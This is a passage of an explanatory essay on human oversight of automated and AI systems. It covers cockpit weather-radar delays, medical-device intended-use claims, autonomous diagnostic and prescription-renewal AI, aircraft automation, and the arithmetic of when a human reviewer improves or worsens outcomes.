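On 3 March 2020, a private pilot was flying two passengers through cloud over Georgia in a single-engined Piper. A controller offered a heading that would keep him out of the heavier rain and then take him through a gap. The pilot objected that it pointed him at a build-up of cloud and said he had a gap he could fly straight through. The controller told him to expect about four miles of moderate rain, starting in about a mile, and let him choose. A few minutes later, the aircraft broke up in the air, killing all three people on board. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2023) concluded that the pilot had probably steered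 by the weather display, and listed his reliance on outdated information as a contributing cause.

The newest image he could have seen before turning had a time stamp of 16:24, about six minutes earlier, and the investigators found a lag of 6 to 12 minutes from the start of the radar scan. Aviation Week reports that the line of storms was moving at 25 knots. In ten minutes it would have moved

25 × 10 ÷ 60 = 4.2 nautical miles,

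about the width of the band of rain that the controller described. New showers were also filling the gaps, so the opening on the display may no longer have existed anywhere.

The hazard assessment covered lost or corrupted information, but this delay was a normal feature of the service, so an assessor looking only for malfunctions would have missed it.

Experienced pilots can make this mistake too. In August 2019, a flight instructor with more than 5,000 hours tried to fly between two storm cells shown on his display over North Carolina. The aircraft fell about 11,000 feet in 36 seconds, and then its engine failed. It came down under its emergency parachute, and both people on board survived. A second NTSB *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists the pilot's use of delayed images to avoid nearby storms as a cause.

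The NTSB warned pilots in 2012 that weather radar images in the cockpit can be older than the display indicates. AOPA, the aircraft owners' association, reported that five people had died before that alert in an aircraft whose last three images should have shown an age of one minute, when the weather in them was six to almost eight minutes old. In extreme cases, the data can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicates. Manufacturers also warn pilots, and Garmin's *NEXRAD (FIS-B)* manual page tells them never to use the images to manoeuvre near hazardous weather.

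A columnist for Aviation Week found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analysis mentioned these images. Nobody has counted the flights on which pilots used them to stay well clear of a storm, so the images may prevent more accidents than they contribute to. The columnist also cites a 2004 FAA study in which sharper images seemed likely to encourage pilots to continue, expecting to fly around or between storms. Sharper images can therefore encourage the use that the hazard rating excludes.

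In *Use of Flight Deck Displays of Digital Weather and Aeronautical Information* (2024), the FAA now tells pilots to assume that radar images are at least seven to eight minutes older than their time stamp and to use them only to avoid bad weather by a wide margin. It also asks airlines and other certificated operators to assess the risk of missing or conflicting information, and says the assessed severity should be no worse than "Minor".

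### What manufacturers gain from a modest claim

Manufacturers have a reason to describe their software as advice, since a lower tier can bring a lower risk class. They make this claim at the classification stage. Ho (2023) notes in *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance* that American regulators don't expect a manufacturer at that stage to have the data it will need for approval. The same company may then market the product as saving time, which gives hospitals a reason to spend less time checking.

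It is hard to tell how often companies claim one role for a product and sell it for another. *How AI should be used in radiology* examined the intended-use statements of 139 commercial AI products. More than half (78) lacked at least three essential items, and only 29 specified the patients the product was for. In 13 cases, a disclaimer contradicted the product's claimed function. A radiologist might read such a statement carefully and still not know what to check.

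*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the advertising for 119 devices with the FDA's clearance summaries. Fifteen companies advertised AI features that the summaries didn't mention, and eight more hinted at them. The study tested only whether a product contained AI, not whether its seller promised a diagnosis where the FDA had cleared a triage tool. It shows that advertising can differ from the clearance, but not that manufacturers routinely understate a product's role.

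### Misuse that regulators can foresee

Regulators have limited power over users. Clinicians in the United States may use products outside their cleared purpose, as BioWorld noted when the FDA sent its stroke letter. The FDA responded by reminding providers of the intended use and working with manufacturers to inform them.

Regulators have more power over manufacturers. European law forbids manufacturers to suggest in advertising that a device has uses beyond its stated purpose. In the United States, advertising can be evidence that a company intends a further use, which may then need its own clearance. But under a rule that the FDA revised in 2021, a company's knowledge that doctors use its device in another way isn't enough by itself to show that the company intends that use. A manufacturer that knows doctors are using its triage tool for diagnosis therefore doesn't have to change its claim,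 provided that it doesn't encourage this use.

ISO 14971 and European law partly close this gap by requiring manufacturers to analyse reasonably foreseeable misuse. Since the FDA's letter, a maker of stroke software can hardly call diagnostic use unforeseeable, so it has to estimate the harm from a missed clot when nobody reads the scan carefully, and reduce that harm if it can. When the FDA clears a device, it can also require a warning about a use the manufacturer hasn't claimed, if that use is likely and could cause harm.

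The weather images suggest that warnings alone are a weak remedy. Design changes could do more. A display could show the age of its oldest radar data, or stop pilots from zooming in far enough to pick out a narrow gap. Stroke software could record whether anyone opened the full scan before the team made a decision. Each change has a drawback. For example, a coarser picture is less useful for planning a route.

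Regulators could also reopen the rating when the use changes. In its 2005 guidance, the FAA told applicants to check its assumptions about how pilots used the images, and to carry out a new hazard assessment if those assumptions were wrong. However, this applied to companies seeking approval for a design, so the guidance did not require anyone to reassess a display already in the cockpit when pilots began to use it differently.

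### Who answers for the error

If the software's official role is to advise, the person who followed its advice is likely to get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can bear the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, where operators had limited control over the automation.

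The Georgia crash fits this description in part. The pilot had rejected a controller's routing, and the manuals warned against what he did. But the age shown on his display differed from the actual age of the weather, and the NTSB found no pilots' guide or industry literature that explained how large the difference could be. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and it publicised the display's weakness. Still, a court or newspaper that read only the probable cause would learn mainly about what the pilot did.

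Ben Green, who studies technology policy, objects to the oversight rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do the tasks these policies give them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green would require the agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit the plan to public review.

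Green wrote about governments, and many medical devices already need some evidence of their own performance. Green's objection is stronger for American software that falls outside device regulation because a clinician can review its reasoning, which means the possibility of a human check replaces that evidence.

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. They want the law to specify what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, slow a decision down, give reasons for it, treat the people affected with dignity or accept responsibility. These jobs need different working conditions, and some conflict. A nurse whose job is to start sepsis treatment quickly may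 do better with a firm protocol. UC Davis may have had good reasons to choose speed, but a nurse who must act quickly, like a pilot trained to obey a collision warning at once, can't also count as a full check on false alerts.

The best reply to Green, also in this list, is that a human check can be worth having even if it catches few errors. A dermatologist who signs a diagnosis can explain it, and the patient can ask questions, refuse the treatment or complain to a licensing body. Patients may consent to a doctor who uses software but not to software alone. Clinicians who disagree with an output can also reveal a fault that the software's developers missed, if the hospital records their reasons and someone reads them.

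Most of these benefits don make a wrong output less likely to hurt the current patient, so they can justify keeping the dermatologist but not lowering the hazard rating. Learning is a partial exception, because reporting a fault today may protect later patients. It also depends more than the other benefits on staff disagreeing honestly with the software, which a hospital discourages if it disciplines nurses who override an alert and turn out to be wrong.

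## When is it safer to remove the human check?

Regulators usually ask for more evidence as people do less of the work, on the assumption that a human check prevents more harm than it causes. That assumption can fail. A person may reject a correct result or respond too late. If the check requires a specialist whom few patients manage to see, many of them get no diagnosis at all. A few systems already act or diagnose without anyone reviewing each case, or may soon do so:

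| System | What it is meant to do without review | Machine learning? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore | Detect eye disease caused by diabetes | Yes | Authorised in the US since 2018 |
| ChestLink | Report normal chest X-rays | Yes | Certified in Europe since 2022 |
| Doctronic | Renew prescriptions | Yes | Utah pilot, with doctors still approving every renewal after seven months |
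| Garmin Autoland | Land a small aircraft in an emergency | No | Certified since 2020 |
| Auto GCAS | Pull a fighter jet away from the ground | No | In service since 2014 |
| Airbus autopilot with TCAS | Fly the collision-avoidance manoeuvre | No | Certified since 2009 |

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices. IDx-DR is AI software that ordinary clinics can use to screen for this damage. When the FDA authorised it in April 2018, it became the first AI diagnostic system on the American market that needs no clinician to interpret its result, according to Ho. A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either reports more than mild disease and refers the patient to a specialist, or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. The authorisation covers adults with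 diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease.

The main evidence was a trial of 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018. A specialist reading centre decided who had the disease, using more detailed images than the software had. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the software detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Of the 581 patients the software cleared, 25 (about 1 in 23) had disease that needed a specialist.

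A specialist examines everyone the software refers, which catches false alarms, but nobody checks negative results. If the software misses the disease, the patient's main protection is that the disease usually progresses slowly and the next test is only a year away, although the same software may miss the same damage again.

The best argument for this arrangement is that many patients never see a specialist. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to an AI eye test during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. (The FDA had authorised the software only for adults.) Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the other group. If 100 such patients had the disease, even an eye doctor who never missed anything would find only 22 of them. Software that detects 87% would find 87. Only 64%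 of the patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist, but that would still be

87 × 0.64 = 56 patients.

The calculation uses a detection rate from adults, and attendance at eye exams is better in some places. Where nearly everyone already sees an eye doctor, the software would have to match the doctor's accuracy to be the safer choice.

The FDA has since cleared competing systems, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. American clinics have had a billing code for automated eye tests since 2021.

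### Scans that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read the rest. Hospitals introduce it in stages. The software first analyses old X-rays, then drafts reports for radiologists to confirm, and only then reports by itself.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated how ChestLink would perform at four Danish hospitals, using past X-rays from 1,529 patients. ChestLink classified 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as not clearly normal, while the radiologists' original reports described an abnormality in 72% of them. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because it only had to avoid calling an abnormal X-ray normal, and because radiologists may leave out a harmless finding that the referring doctor already knows about.

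ChestLink achieved this by being very cautious. It would have reported only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays, so it would have saved the radiologists little work. It would also have reported ten abnormal X-rays as normal, including one with a critical finding, so 1 in 13 of its 130 reports would have been wrong. A hospital that looked only at the 99.1% sensitivity could easily overlook this error rate, which is what matters to a patient with a "normal" report.

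Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, analyse a similar design for prostate cancer as a legal case study, not a product in use. The AI would give the final diagnosis on MRI scans that it classifies with high confidence as free of significant cancer, and they cite an estimate that such sorting could reduce radiologists' workload by 12.5%. They put the software in class III, the highest European device class. ChestLink is in class IIb and IDx-DR obtained its European certificate in class IIa, although all three would clear some patients without a human reader. The difference may come partly from changes in the rules, but it also reflects how dangerous the disease is, so the class is a poor guide to how much the software does alone.

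With designs like these, humans have to oversee the system as a whole, and Shojaei and colleagues found little guidance on how to do that. European device law requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents, which the AI Act does not. But a cancer that the software missed may not be discovered for a year or more, and someone then has to trace it back to the old scan.

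### One radiologist instead of two

The evidence from breast screening is much stronger, because researchers have tested a smaller human role in a large randomised trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a procedure in which AI software, trained on earlier mammograms, gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

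Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 53,043 women to the AI procedure and 52,872 to standard reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In earlier results, the AI procedure reduced the reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

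Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, since some would never have harmed the patient. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

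| | AI procedure | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did.

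MASAI is good evidence that a second radiologist isn't needed for every mammogram if AI chooses which ones get a second reading. It can't show whether the first radiologist is needed, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. Because the AI both marked and sorted the mammograms, nobody can tell how much each task contributed to the improvement. The result is compatible with the NHS experiment described earlier, because software can weaken the human check and still help radiologists find more cancers overall.

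### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot would let software make a treatment decision. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company Doctronic to use its AI to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a new drug or change a treatment. The contract's list of 192 permitted drugs excludes controlled substances but includes blood thinners and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, so a wrong renewal can be serious.

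A patient first proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and laboratory tests. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

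The contract reduces the doctors' checks in stages. For the first 250 patients, doctors review renewals before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000, after it does. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic has to report how often doctors agree with the AI, but the contract's list of benchmarks has no pass mark. To support its application, the company offered a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. Those visits involved diagnosing new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

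After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The figures from the first five months work out as follows for every 100 requests:

- The AI recommended renewing 72. The first doctor agreed with about 66 of these and wanted more information on the rest.
- A second doctor approved most of the rest, which left about 2 renewals that neither doctor found appropriate.
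- The AI declined 28, and doctors thought it had been too cautious with about 9 of them.

This looks encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, both doctors could unknowingly approve a dangerous renewal. The state has started an independent review. Even if doctors find no dangerous renewal among the first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 80.

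The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident about three months into the pilot. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Doctronic argues that people stop taking necessary drugs when they can't get a renewal. If so, a slow human check also does harm. But showing that the pilot prevents this harm would require evidence that its users would otherwise have gone without their medicine.

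Doctors' organisations objected early. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's suspension. The American College of Physicians argued that a renewal request can be a chance to spot a worsening illness or a complication of the drug, which a check of the prescription alone would miss. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot but pointed out that the state can change or cancel it if it doesn't meet safety benchmarks.

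The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began offering new AI-written prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Doctors review these prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. This limited review is easier to defend because the drugs' usual side effects are redness and dryness. A second renewal pilot, by August AI, will have outside evaluators and a formula for grading each drug's risk, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

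Prescriptions under the Doctronic contract still carry a clinician's name, but the name is no longer evidence that a clinician reviewed them. The state won't discipline clinicians who merely lend their name and rely on the AI, which protects them from blame for decisions they didn't make. Patients keep their right to sue the company.

### Aircraft that act when the pilot can't

Garmin Autoland is for small aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses a runway based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engine. It follows rules that engineers programmed and tested in advance, and the FAA certified it in 2020 under ordinary aircraft rules. A pilot who is able to fly can switch it off.

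Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system took over automatically. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and could have flown the aircraft, but they left Autoland in control, and the aircraft landed safely near Denver.

One landing is very little evidence of how often the system would fail. But even a system that failed one time in ten would be worth having. If the only pilot is unconscious and no passenger can fly, nearly everyone on board would die without it, and it would save most of them. The harder requirement to meet is that the system must not take over from a healthy pilot and cause an accident, so the pilot can cancel it.

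Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns, or concentrate on a target and don't notice the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding the collision third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment it could still save the aircraft, when an alert pilot would already have acted. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

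On some Airbus airliners, the autopilot can also follow instructions from TCAS, the collision avoidance system. The A380 was the first to be certified for this, in 2009. Since pilots have often responded more slowly or weakly than the designers of TCAS assumed, an automatic response should be more reliable. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot, but they have less time to question an instruction that the aircraft is already following.

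Leaving out a pilot on a normal flight is much harder to justify. EASA commissioned a study of airliners flown by a single pilot, either throughout the flight or only during cruise while a second pilot rested. According to the study, published in 2025, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that letting one pilot rest during cruise was as safe as keeping two at the controls with current cockpit designs. Among the problems were that the pilot flying could fall ill or asleep unnoticed, the resting pilot could be groggy after waking, and the two could not cross-check each other's work during the rest. EASA turned instead to research on "smart cockpit" technology that might first make flights with two pilots safer.

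The study looked at conventional cockpits, so it doesn't rule out a future AI co-pilot, though EASA's draft guidance on Level 3 AI doesn't give permission to fly with one. Autoland and Auto GCAS step in after the human check has failed, so anything they save is a gain. But a replacement for the second pilot would have to make up for every small error that pilots now catch in each other's work.

### When the AI is better than its checker

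In all these cases, the best reason for removing the check was that the person was absent, late or overworked. The decision is harder when the person is available and attentive but less accurate than the machine.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which the company published in *Science* on 22 October. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

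Microsoft had published earlier results for the same system in June 2025 in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which gave the AI's score as up to 85%, more than four times that of experienced physicians. The Stack, in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, noted that 21 American and British doctors had taken part, and asked whether a system good at rare diseases would recognise common ones. The AI also did better than the physicians on the emergency cases in the *Science* study, which partly answers that question.

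These scores don't show what would happen if physicians reviewed the AI's diagnoses, because that depends on when they would overrule it. Take 100 of the very hard cases, of which the AI gets 83 right and 17 wrong. Let *c* be the share of its wrong diagnoses that the physician corrects, and *w* the share of its right diagnoses that the physician replaces with a wrong one. The number of correct diagnoses then changes by

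17 × *c* − 83 × *w*.

The check reduces errors only if *w* is less than about a fifth of *c* (17 ÷ 83 = 0.20). The physicians in this table are invented:

| Physician | Corrects AI's errors (*c*) | Spoils correct diagnoses (*w*) | Errors removed | Errors added | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrules the AI | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 83 |
| Overrules it rarely | 20% | 2% | 3.4 | 1.7 | 84.7 |
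| Overrules it more often | 30% | 10% | 5.1 | 8.3 | 79.8 |

A regulator who looked only at miss rates would prefer the physician in the last row, who catches more of the AI's errors than the physician in the row above. But about five more in 100 of that physician's patients get a wrong diagnosis. If physicians ignored the AI and always used their own diagnosis, only 36 diagnoses in 100 would be correct.

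The more accurate the AI, the fewer mistaken overrides it takes for a human check to do net harm. If an AI is right 99% of the time and the physician corrects 30% of its errors, the check does net harm once the physician wrongly changes more than 0.3% of the correct results. People may find it hard to override the AI so rarely. The air traffic controllers described earlier rejected about a quarter of their own solutions when these appeared to come from a computer. If physicians wrongly replaced a quarter of the AI's correct diagnoses on the hard cases, they would add about 21 errors and remove at most 17.

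### What the accuracy figures leave out

Simulated cases differ from medical practice because someone has already selected the facts and written them down, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom, describe it misleadingly or look much sicker than the test results suggest. A generalist with a very hard case would also normally consult a specialist, so the check that a hospital would actually provide may be far more accurate than 36%. These differences are a good reason to test the AI on real patients before letting it work alone, but a weaker reason to let generalists overrule it until then, because nobody has shown that their overrides would be right more often than wrong.

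Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. Suppose the physician in the last row of the table removes 5.1 errors that would each have killed a patient, and adds 8.3 that each cause an unnecessary scan. Nearly everyone would want that check, although it lowers overall accuracy. If the harms were reversed, the check would be even worse than the table suggests. A hospital could reduce the risk of a reviewer adding serious errors by limiting when the reviewer may overrule the AI alone. For example, a doctor might be free to order another test or start urgent treatment against the AI's advice, but need a colleague's agreement to send home a patient whom the AI considers seriously ill.

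The most serious objection concerns faults that affect many people at once. If 1,000 doctors each make their own mistakes, no single misunderstanding is likely to harm all their patients. Every copy of a program, however, can make the same mistake on the same day. Imagine that a drug regulator warns against combining two common medicines and nobody updates the renewal software. If it wrongly renews 500 prescriptions a day and a reviewer notices after 30 days, it has by then made

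500 × 30 = 15,000 wrong renewals.

Aircraft have the same weakness, since every 737 MAX of the original design carried the same version of MCAS. But once engineers find such a fault, they can correct it everywhere, which is impossible with the habits of 1,000 doctors.

A person doesn't have to review every case to discover a common fault. Suppose that software renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check a random 5% of them, the lowest share that the Utah contract allows in its last phase. If 100 of the renewals contain the same obvious fault, the chance that at least one of these ends up in the sample is

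1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994, or more than 99%.

If only 10 contain it, the chance falls to

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40%.

A monthly sample would therefore catch the drug-warning fault, but only after thousands of patients had received the wrong renewal. It would probably miss a rarer fault that month, even if that fault were deadlier.
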